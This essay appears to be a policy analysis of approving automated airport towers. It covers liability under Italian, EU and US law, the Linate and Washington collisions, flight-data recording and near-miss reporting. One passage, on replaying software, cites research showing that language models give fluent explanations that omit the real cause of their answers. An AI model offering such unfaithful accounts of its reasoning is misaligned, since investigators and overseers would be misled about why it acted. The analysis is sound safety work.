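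California gave robotaxi companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Traffic could continue without Cruise, but an airport that has dismissed its controllers and sold airlines the extra capacity could not operate so easily without its software. The power to suspend that software would therefore be much weaker in practice.

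The best approach is probably to examine the tower system's design thoroughly, then permit its use in stages. EASA or another design authority would examine one fixed version, including functions not yet in use. The authority responsible for the airport would then release functions one at a time, each with its own operating limits. Before each stage, it would write down what evidence would allow the next stage and what would end the current one. Otherwise, it could come to treat two years without an accident as proof that the system is safe.

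Each permission should also expire after a fixed time unless the provider applies to renew it. The provider would then have to show that the evidence is still good, whereas a permanent approval would leave the regulator to prove that something had become unsafe. Expiry works only if the airport can manage without the software. The provider would therefore have to keep enough practised controllers to run the scheduled traffic until the regulator had decided on renewal, even if the software had worked faultlessly.

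## Assigning responsibility before an accident

Before approving an automated tower, a regulator should know who will be responsible if two aircraft collide there. Responsibility involves four questions: who pays the victims, who may be punished, who must explain what happened, and who must correct the fault. Each can have a different answer, and a law that settles one may leave the others open.

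In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter, twelve years after one of its aircraft crashed in the Sahel and killed all 116 people on board, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. The fine was €225,000, less than €2,000 for each person who died, and was the maximum according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). A fine does not compensate anybody, and this one is probably too small to change how much an airline spends on safety. The families were still relieved by the verdict, presumably because a court had finally found somebody at fault.

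### Who answers today

*Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management* (Contissa, 2011) points out that the Chicago Convention obliges states to provide air navigation services as far as they find it practicable, but gives victims no right to sue. Victims have to rely on other treaties or national law. In 2006, for example, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable for the Swiss provider's mistakes in the Überlingen collision, because Germany had never validly delegated control of that airspace.

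A passenger on an international flight usually claims from the airline first. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must pay for a death or injury up to a limit even if it did nothing wrong. The limit is now 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit of the International Monetary Fund), or about $200,000, up from 113,100 when Contissa wrote. The airline can avoid paying more than the limit by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else, such as the air navigation service provider, caused the accident. The convention has no rules for claims against the provider, so those depend on national law.

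Providers generally pay for their controllers' mistakes, because employers are liable for what employees do at work. Controllers seldom pay anything themselves but may lose their licences or go to prison. Contissa expected automation to move liability from controllers and pilots towards the organisations that build and run the technology. He compared the user of an automated system to an employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if it was unforeseeable. The comparison suits an automated tower, since a provider that installs the software has chosen to rely on its decisions.

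The manufacturer's contract with the provider will usually limit its liability, but those limits do not bind victims, who never signed the contract. Courts in the United States have treated aeronautical charts as products. One judge found a chart of the approach to Las Vegas defective, even though its information was correct, because its graphics departed from the publisher's usual style and misled the reader. A tower display could be defective in the same way if every number on it was correct but the layout misled the supervisor.

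### The Linate prosecutions

On 8 October 2001, an airliner taking off in thick fog from Milan's Linate airport hit a small business jet that had strayed onto the runway. The collision killed 118 people, including four airport workers in a building that the airliner struck.

The appeal judgment, which the victims' association Comitato 8 ottobre published as *Svolgimento del processo*, describes how the accident happened. The controller told the jet's crew to use taxiway R5, but they took R6, which crossed the runway. Their reply left out part of the instruction and mentioned a point, S4, that did not exist on R5. The controller failed to work out where they were and let them continue. General visibility was about 50 metres, so he could not see them, and he had no ground radar. The old radar had failed for good in November 1999, and its replacement had been on order or under discussion since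 1994. The taxiway markings were hard to read, and the controller could not switch the red lights before the runway on and off to signal a stop.

Four of the eleven defendants went through an ordinary trial. Two worked for ENAV, the Italian air navigation service provider, and two for ENAC, the aviation regulator.

| Defendant | Trial, 2004 | Appeal, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (ENAV) | 8 years | 3 years |
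| Chief executive (ENAV) | 6½ years | 6½ years |
| Linate airport director (ENAC) | 8 years | Acquitted |
| Head of the Milan airports office (ENAC) | 6½ years | Acquitted |

The Irish Times' *Four officials jailed over Italy's worst air disaster* reports that the controller's initial prison sentence was twice what prosecutors wanted. The appeal judges called his error gross, but they described a tower controller as the last link in the chain, and the weakest if he lacks proper support. His mistake had taken a few seconds, whereas the managers' neglect had gone on for years. After the accident, under pressure from the minister, ENAV got a ground radar working in about 45 days.

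The chief executive argued that he had delegated the matter, but the trial court rejected this because the delegate lacked the means to act. One delegate could spend only 75 million lire, about €39,000, while the chief executive had himself moved 5 billion lire to a radar at another airport. An approver can apply the same test to the person a provider names as responsible for tower software by asking how much that person can spend without permission.

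The appeal judges cleared the airport director because doing his supposed duty would not have changed the outcome. At most, he could have banned aircraft from R6 in fog, but the controller had already sent the jet to R5. The same reasoning should protect the supervisor of an automated tower who needed 39 seconds to stop a landing and had only 26.

Italy's highest criminal court upheld the prison terms of five people in February 2008, according to the Associated Press's *Convictions Stand in Milan Airport Crash* (2008). It also upheld the acquittals of the two ENAC officials (AVIONEWS's *Linate massacre, final act*). Three other managers had already accepted three-year terms in a plea bargain. In Comitato 8 ottobre's *Information on the Status of the Ordinary Trial*, a lawyer for the victims wrote that those terms and the controller's were remitted in full, and shared the families' bitterness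 that the three managers would not spend a day in jail.

The controllers' federation IFATCA condemned the 2004 sentences and asked for a European study of controllers' criminal liability, according to FlightGlobal's *Anger at jail terms for controllers and managers found guilty of negligence*. A widow told reporters that the important thing was the conviction, which would serve as an example. The prosecutions reached senior managers, which is rare, but they took more than six years, and the first court gave the controller a longer sentence than it gave his chief executive.

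### Whether anybody is to blame for a learning machine

The Linate judges could blame managers because the radar had been missing for almost two years. But an automated tower could clear an aircraft onto an occupied runway even though its supplier, provider and regulator had all done their work properly. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that there may be nobody we can justly blame for such an event.

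Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning in service, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The programmers never chose that behaviour, and the building's owner could not have foreseen it.

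Like Bainbridge, Matthias doubted that a person could supervise a machine that acts faster or has better information. He added that anyone who could post an expert beside every machine would not need the machine. In his view, society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and facing the responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap is weaker when a regulator has fixed the tower software in one version, because the software's behaviour no longer changes after the tests. But fixing the version does not close the gap completely. Matthias was also concerned about neural networks that have finished learning, because engineers cannot read their rules directly and have to infer what the networks have learned from how they behave.

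In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions under which people can keep "meaningful human control" over a system without making each of its decisions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts that others may rightly blame them for its effects. An automated tower could meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and having a badly informed supervisor would not guarantee that it does.

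Tracing is hard in a large organisation. The engineer who understands how the software behaves in fog may have no say over whether the tower uses it, and the executive who decides may have read only a summary. The provider would have to train the executive to understand the main risks, or give the engineer the power to stop the project.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with such machines. A simpler objection is that a person who chooses to install an unpredictable machine can be held responsible for taking that risk. Matthias partly anticipated this objection when he accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without warning of its dangers.

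The objection works well for three of the four questions, because a provider can pay, explain and repair without having controlled the particular clearance. It works less well for punishment, because a serious criminal conviction normally requires the person to have done something wrong. If the provider took every reasonable precaution and the software made a very rare error, there may be no culprit. That could still be just, although the widow at Linate might have disagreed.

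### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observed that blame for an accident tends to fall on the human closest to an automated system, even if that person barely controlled it. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. The computer treated the more extreme readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again whenever the pilots lowered the nose enough to help. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of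 that kind, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish attributes part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so only the pilot appears to have failed. An approver could easily create the same situation in a tower by certifying software that sounds an alarm 26 seconds before a landing and assuming that the supervisor will take over from there.

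Her other main example on the road is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Uber never faced criminal charges, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not blameless, because she had been looking down, but Uber had chosen to rely on her attention.

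Elish does not claim that this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. She also studied public perceptions of blame more than legal rulings. Linate partly fits her account. The first court punished the controller as heavily as anyone, but the appeal judges reduced his punishment. They could do so because a missing radar is easy to understand. A court may find it much harder to recognize that a company trained its software on too few foggy nights.

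### Just culture and a sliding scale

Controllers who expect punishment for every mistake will stop reporting mistakes, and their employer will learn about hazards only from accidents. European aviation law tries to prevent this through just culture. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the legal definition, which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training". It does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

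Just culture mainly restrains employers and regulators. Prosecutors can still bring cases under national criminal law, and they have won convictions against controllers in Italy and Japan and against managers over the Überlingen collision.

The definition is also difficult to apply when software gives advice. Baumgartner and Malakis, both working controllers, note that controllers receive no formal training in neural networks or their limits. If a controller follows a peculiar suggestion and an accident results, it's hard to say what their training should have led them to do. They conclude that the burden moves to the organisation, which must provide the training and answer for the "black box". They also want the principle to cover engineers and testers. That seems sensible for an automated tower, where the mistake to be reported may well be an engineer's, such as mislabelling a thousand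 images of vehicles.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (Franchina, 2023) describes two dilemmas, in which a controller ignores advice that turns out to be right or follows advice that turns out to be wrong. In both cases a court has to decide whether to judge the controller by what the software advised. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) predicts that controllers who reject advice will be blamed if separation is then lost, even if the advice was optional. A controller who fears this will tend to follow doubtful advice. The provider should therefore state in its manual that rejecting advice for a recorded reason is not misconduct, although the manual will not bind a court.

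Franchina, a professor of transport law and former legal expert at Eurocontrol, proposes a sliding scale of liability. Courts normally ask what a person intended or could foresee, and whether their conduct caused the harm. Under his proposal, courts would keep these tests when a human supervises the AI or when people can see how it works, and adapt them when the AI acts autonomously or when people can't see how it reached its answer. He prefers this to strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were not at fault.

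The scale works poorly for a supervisor with a veto, the case that matters most here. It counts this arrangement as human supervision, so the ordinary tests would apply, and the provider could blame a supervisor who had almost no time to act. IFATCA's policy is better because it would reduce a controller's responsibility in line with both the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. An approver could measure that ability with the time budget for stopping a landing. It could be fair to hold a supervisor responsible for ignoring an alarm that came when the aircraft was three nautical miles out, but not one that came at one mile.

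### Suing the supplier in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it easier for victims to claim compensation from a software company. It explicitly covers software, including AI and cloud-based programs, and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product.

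Victims have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court may consider how the product could learn new behaviour after sale. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons.

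The directive helps to keep a supervisor from taking the blame for the system's failure, at least financially. If a defect and a third party's failure together cause the damage, the supplier remains liable to the victim in full. It could not reduce a bereaved family's compensation by arguing that the supervisor should have pressed the button, although it could later ask the provider to share the cost.

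But the directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, so an airline could not use it to recover the price of an aircraft. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. A supplier of neural networks might try this defence, although a defect that more tests would have exposed should not qualify. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, but a tower system may stay in use longer. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

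The provider is not normally liable under the directive, because it uses the product rather than makes it. That changes if the provider develops the software for its own use or substantially modifies it outside the manufacturer's control. A provider that retrains purchased software on local traffic data could therefore unintentionally become a manufacturer in law. The approver should ask for a written agreement on who may retrain the software.

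### Suing the government in the United States

The FAA runs most large American towers, so victims of an accident at one would usually sue the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them claim for a government employee's negligence, but its discretionary-function exception bars some claims. The exception does not apply if a specific rule prescribed what the employee had to do. If the employee had a choice, the government is immune when the decision was the kind that weighs social, economic or political policy, even if it was a bad one.

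The discretionary function exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover a controller's ordinary mistakes. A federal appeals court held this in 1955, in a case over two aircraft that collided on approach to Washington's National Airport. In December 2025 the government admitted liability for that year's collision near the same airport, partly because a controller had not followed the FAA's procedure for letting pilots keep visual separation. By contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the exception protected the FAA's choice to certify aircraft by spot checks.

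Automating a tower could therefore stop accident victims from claiming against the government. If a controller clears an airliner onto an occupied runway, the victims can sue over the clearance. If software gives the clearance, the government can argue that the only human decisions were to buy the software and set its limits, and that these balanced safety against cost and staffing. The Act does not allow strict liability either, so the victims would still have to identify a negligent employee. They could sue the supplier under state law, but the supplier might argue that it had built what the government specified, a defence that has protected military contractors.

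The FAA could reduce the problem by writing specific, mandatory rules for the software. For example, an order could require staff to suspend automatic landing clearances whenever a runway camera fails. Employees would have no discretion to ignore that order, so victims could bring a negligence claim if one did. Congress could go further and accept liability for clearances that software issues, even if no employee was negligent.

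### Looking for liability while the system is still a design

These problems are easier to solve before anyone builds the tower. A European research project called ALIAS (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems), in which Contissa took part, developed a method for this in the early 2010s. The method produces a "Legal Case", a document meant to address liability roughly as a safety case addresses accidents.

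The team first describes the system, its level of automation and the tasks of everyone involved. It then imagines failures and writes short accident stories from them. For each story, lawyers work out who might be liable, under which law, and what facts a claimant would have to prove. The team decides whether each person or organisation carries an acceptable share of the risk. If not, it looks for changes to the design, the procedures, the training, the contracts or the law. Finally, it records its reasoning in the Legal Case. The researchers tried the method on a newer generation of airborne collision avoidance system.

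The method is useful because it can show that a design flaw and a legal flaw have the same cause. If the supervisor in the story would be liable for failing to act within 26 seconds, moving the alarm earlier protects both the passengers and the supervisor. But the method covers only the accidents the team thinks of. A provider could also misuse it to push risk onto the party with the weakest legal representation, so controllers and the regulator should take part in the analysis.

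### One collision under three arrangements

A short story of the ALIAS kind might be set at the small airport imagined earlier, now placed in an EU country. A student pilot and an instructor land on a misty evening and turn off the runway, but stop too soon, with their plane's tail still over the runway's edge. The camera software reports that the runway is clear. An airliner arriving from abroad lands and hits the tail, killing the student and the instructor and injuring ten passengers. The software went on the market in 2027.

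In the first arrangement, the software advises and a controller decides. The screen shows "runway vacated", and the controller, who cannot see through the mist, clears the airliner to land. In the second, the software issues the clearance itself, and a supervisor can veto it. A separate sensor raises an alarm when the airliner is one mile away. In the third, nobody is on duty, and the monitoring program uses the same camera as the software it monitors.

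| | Controller with advice | Supervisor with veto | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The provider if the controller was negligent, and the supplier if the advice was defective | Mainly the supplier, and the provider if it was negligent in relying on the veto | The supplier, and the provider if its managers were negligent |
| Who may face punishment? | The controller, and managers who ignored known faults | The supervisor, despite having too little time, and managers who designed the job | Managers or engineers with a provable fault of their own, or nobody |
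| Who must explain? | The controller for the clearance, and the provider for using the advice | The provider for the clearance, and the supervisor for the response to the alarm | The provider, but no individual unless the approval names one |
| Who must put it right? | The provider and the supplier | The provider and the supplier | The provider and the supplier, with no staff to run the airport meanwhile |

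In all three cases the injured passengers can claim from their airline first. The student and the instructor were not airline passengers, so their families depend more on claims against the provider and the supplier. The supplier may argue that the crew of the light aircraft stopped in the wrong place, and the directive lets a court reduce compensation for a victim's own fault. But the software's purpose was to detect aircraft that had not cleared the runway, so this argument is unlikely to help the supplier much.

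Punishment changes the most. The controller made a decision and can explain it, and a court can compare it with what other controllers would have done. The supervisor made no decision until the alarm, and then had too little time to stop the landing. On the reasoning of the Linate appeal, a court should acquit the supervisor, but perhaps only after years of hearings. When nobody is on duty, prosecutors have to look back to whoever accepted a monitor that shared a camera with the main software. That person may deserve more blame than the supervisor, but a prosecutor will find it harder to single out one of the dozens of people who signed documents.

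The duty to explain a clearance is the easiest to lose when a tower is automated. A controller can tell an investigator why a clearance seemed safe, but without a controller the explanation has to come from recordings and engineers, and the provider and supplier may each refer victims' families to the other. The approval should therefore state which organisation explains a clearance, to whom and by what deadline.

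### What a named executive, strict liability and insurance would change

EU Regulation 2017/373 already requires each provider to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the provider can pay for its activities and carry them out properly. For an automated tower, the regulator could make this duty more specific. Before the tower opens, the manager would sign a statement listing the software's known weaknesses. The manager would also have the power to suspend the software and the money to pay for spare controllers. In the example, the families would know whom to question, and one person would be responsible for getting the camera fault fixed.

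The executive could become another crumple zone, blamed like the supervisor for an accident neither could have prevented. So a job title alone should never be enough for a conviction. A prosecutor should have to show that the executive knew or should have known about the shared camera and could have done something about it. The Linate chief executive met that standard because he controlled the radar budget.

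Strict liability would mostly change who pays. If the provider had to compensate every victim of a clearance that software issued, the student's family would not need to find out whether the camera, the training data or the maintenance was at fault. The provider could then recover the supplier's share under their contract. It would also have a reason to buy any precaution that cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, even one that no court would have thought to require. Contissa reports the objection that strict liability overburdens software producers and may hold back useful programs. The burden seems fairer on a provider, which chose to remove the controller and keeps the savings. But a provider may settle quickly, before anyone has explained the accident, so strict liability should come with a separate duty to explain.

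Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay for damage after an accident. European rules require providers to arrange cover that suits the possible loss, but they set a minimum amount for airlines and not for these providers. A small company running one automated tower could cause far more damage than it could pay for, so the approver should set a minimum.

Insurers could also price the risk, but they would have little data to base the price on. Suppose that a fatal collision costs €200 million and the imagined airport's software issues 36,500 takeoff and landing clearances a year. If one clearance in 10 million leads to such a collision, the expected cost is €730,000 a year, which might cancel much of the saving from dismissing controllers. If the rate is one in 100 million, the expected cost is €73,000. Ten years without a collision would fit either rate, so the insurer could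 not tell which price was right. A careful insurer would have to inspect the safeguards, such as how early the alarm sounds and whether the monitor has its own camera, and charge less when they are good. If a state-owned provider insures itself, no outside insurer has that incentive to check the safeguards, and taxpayers bear the loss.

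## Recording, investigating and watching for decline

After an incident at a conventional tower, investigators can ask the controller what happened. The controller on duty during the January 2025 helicopter collision near Reagan Washington National Airport told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes beforehand. He said he would have asked for a second controller if two more helicopters had arrived. Radar showed that he had ten aircraft at about that time, but not how well he was coping. In an automated tower, investigators can interview the supervisor, the engineers and the managers, but none of them chose the clearance.

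A controller's account is not perfectly reliable either. This controller recalled noticing the conflict during his scan, but NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) reported in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a conflict alert was sounding less than two seconds before he called the helicopter. Either the scan or the alert could have prompted him, and he may not know which. Investigators used his radio calls to work out where his attention had been, because controllers tend to concentrate on the aircraft they are talking to. Much of the explanation therefore came from recordings, even though investigators could interview the controller. In an automated tower, nearly all of it would come from recordings, so the provider has to decide before the tower opens what to record.

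### What the recorder has to keep

ICAO's Annex 11 requires air traffic units to keep radio and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days. An investigator can use them to establish what the tower transmitted and where the aircraft were, but not which other clearances the software considered. The approval for an automated tower should require the software to record those too.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
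|---|---|
| Camera pictures, radar, weather, flight plans and radio sound, exactly as the software received them | What information was available |
| Software version, settings and any random numbers it used | Whether engineers can run the same program again |
| Options the software considered, with their scores | Whether a go-around was among them, and how close it came to being chosen |
| Confidence in each detection and forecast | Whether the software treated a doubtful picture as certain |
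| Instructions and readbacks, with times | What the tower transmitted, and what the crew confirmed |
| The supervisor's screens, alarms, speech and key presses | What the supervisor could have known and done, and when |
| Who was on duty, which jobs one person was combining, and why | Whether the provider had given the supervisor a manageable job |

It is easy to forget to record what the supervisor sees. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, an internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what the company's remote assistance staff had seen, according to Fortune (2024). Without a record of what a tower supervisor saw, a court could not tell whether the supervisor had a real chance to stop a landing.

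Staffing records can influence decisions before an accident as well as explain them afterwards, because a manager who must record a reason has to think of one. On the night of the Washington collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to separate the two jobs. The tower had once required its shift manager to log the time and reason for combining them, but dropped the rule in 2023. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that dropping the rule made managers less likely to think about the risks.

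Even a perfect recording of the tower's transmissions can mislead about what a crew heard. The controller told the helicopter crew to "pass behind" the airliner, but the crew never heard those words because one of its pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. The record should therefore mark every instruction that the crew did not read back in full.

Storing all this is affordable. Ten cameras that each produce 10 megabits a second would fill 720 gigabytes in a 16-hour day, or about 22 terabytes in a month, which fits on a couple of large hard drives. The pictures should not be compressed further to save space, because a faint shape in the mist might disappear from the record. Somebody also has to check that the recorder works. The NTSB (2026) recommended that the US Army verify its recorded flight data at least every 18 months. A tower could check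 its recordings monthly by replaying a randomly chosen day and confirming that the software issues the same clearances. A body other than the provider or the supplier should hold a copy of the records, so that neither can alter the only version.

### What a replay can establish

Suppose engineers are investigating the earlier example, in which camera software missed a light aircraft's tail in the mist. They run the saved version of the software on the saved pictures and get the same wrong answer. They then change one thing at a time, and find that the software detects the tail if they remove the mist or substitute a larger aircraft. The weakness is evidently small aircraft in mist, so the engineers can search the records for other evenings when it could have caused an accident. Software is easier to investigate than a person in this respect, because nobody can put a human controller back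 into the same evening with less mist.

Some programs give slightly different results each time they run, because they choose partly at random or because their processors finish calculations in a different order. If 600 of 1,000 replays produce the wrong answer, investigators know the software was prone to the error, but they may never find out what triggered it that evening. A replay also can't establish how a crew would have responded to a different instruction. Investigators still need emails, minutes and interviews to learn why the supplier trained the software on so few misty evenings, and why the provider accepted that.

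A supplier may offer explanations written by the software, which look more convenient. A language model can write a fluent paragraph on why it cleared an aircraft to land, but writing that paragraph is a separate task from choosing the clearance, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

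People also give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they did, but with software an investigator can test the reason. If the generated explanation attributes the error to mist, engineers can remove the mist from the input and run the software again. If it still reports a clear runway, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. A generated explanation can therefore help investigators decide what to replay, but they should not accept it as testimony.

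### Who investigates, and who reports

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, through an authority independent of the aviation regulator. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it does not assign blame or liability. EU Regulation 996/2010 contains similar rules. Annex 13 also recommends publishing a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). The NTSB adopted its report on the Washington collision two days before the first anniversary of the accident.

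Under Annex 13, which was written around aircraft, the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative to the investigation, who may bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. The country of a tower's software supplier has no automatic right to do so, but can gain one by providing information or experts at the investigators' request. An approver should not rely on Annex 13 to secure the supplier's help. The approval can require the supplier to provide engineers who understand the software, and to hand over the saved software and the equipment to run it, even if the supplier considers these trade secrets.

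Most near misses are never fully investigated, so learning from them depends on reports, which just culture is meant to encourage. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires controllers, pilots and certain other staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

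These deadlines start only when somebody learns of the event. Suppose the software clears an airliner to land while a van is still leaving the runway. The van gets clear with four seconds to spare, the crew see nothing in the mist, and the supervisor is looking at another screen. The near miss goes unreported without anyone breaking the rules, because nobody knows it happened. This could happen quite often. In a study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events, and many runway near misses are over sooner than that.

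An automated tower therefore needs a separate program that detects near misses and files a report on each one. The approval should treat the provider as aware of the event once the report is filed. Otherwise, the provider could leave reports unread and argue that its 72 hours had not begun.

Everyone involved should receive the report as well. Between April 2023 and March 2025, aircraft near the Washington airport received 366 TCAS orders to climb or descend. Analysts could later confidently identify the other aircraft that triggered the order in only 123 cases. A pilot whose aircraft has no TCAS may never learn of the encounter. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify those involved while the data still exist.

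### The warnings before the Washington collision

The FAA already knew much about the danger before the Washington collision, so better reporting alone would not have prevented it. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which followed the river beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach path. The NTSB found the following records of encounters near the airport.

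| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 600 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Same | 210 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Same | 85 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
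| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Alerts from the FAA's automatic risk-detection system, for all aircraft | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |
| Alerts that the FAA classified as near midair collisions | Same | 0 |

The largest figure is less alarming when compared with the 944,179 airline takeoffs and landings in the period. It amounts to about 13 encounters a day, and many were probably within the rules, since helicopter pilots could agree to keep clear of an airliner by eye. The radar data do not show when they had done so. The 85 closest encounters are harder to excuse, since they occurred more than twice a month and all involved arriving airliners.

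The automatic system was designed to find risky encounters by objective criteria, but FAA staff reviewed its alerts largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Everyone involved in an encounter can follow the rules and still leave almost no safety margin. A manager in the FAA's regional safety office said that reviewers also differed in what they considered a possible collision.

Another statistic was falsely reassuring because it made the airport look safer than most. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 TCAS orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which placed the airport 114th of 257. But TCAS does not issue these orders below 900 feet on descent, so the rate could not reflect the danger where Route 4 passed under the approach.

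Some controllers at the tower did understand the danger. After a near miss in 2013, they formed a working group that proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled that their superiors gave little explanation for not acting. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" were for ground movements. In Aquinas's terms, the controllers had taken counsel and judged correctly, but nobody with the power to move the route gave the command.

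The NTSB listed the placement of the route among the causes of the accident, along with the FAA's failure to review it and act on the available data. It made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One is to define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of such events. Others would require towers to log why they combine controller jobs, and have an outside inspector audit how the FAA's air traffic organisation manages safety.

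A definition and a database would help, but judging from the record, a tower also seems to need a threshold at which someone must act. A rule could have required a named FAA official to change the route, or publish reasons for keeping it, after six of the closest encounters in any six months. Those encounters averaged 2.2 a month, so under that rule the official would probably have had to decide in the first half of 2022.

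The FAA closed that part of Route 4 after the collision and has begun to use proximity data to look for similar risks. In 2025 it tried lowering the traffic pattern at Van Nuys Airport in California by 200 feet. Early data showed fewer TCAS alerts for aircraft landing at nearby Burbank, so the FAA made the change permanent, according to its *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*. But Homendy (2026) complained in her July *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the serious gaps, though she credited Congress with some progress.

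### What Cruise left out

The FAA failed to act on records it held, but a regulator may also have to rely on a company's description of records the company controls. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

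By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to findings that Cruise published from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate. Cruise staff met several regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company had decided to let the "video speak for itself".

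That afternoon Cruise sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The report had to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a later report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

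Cruise therefore disclosed the recording but withheld the most important fact. The provider of an automated tower could do this much more easily, by handing over 22 terabytes of data and waiting for someone to find the relevant ten seconds. Bovens would call that transparency rather than accountability. The approval should require a named manager to sign a plain account of every serious event, including what the software did after the first error.

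California suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely on 24 October, with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two kinds of reason: the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. Nine people left the company over its response, and its chief executive also left.

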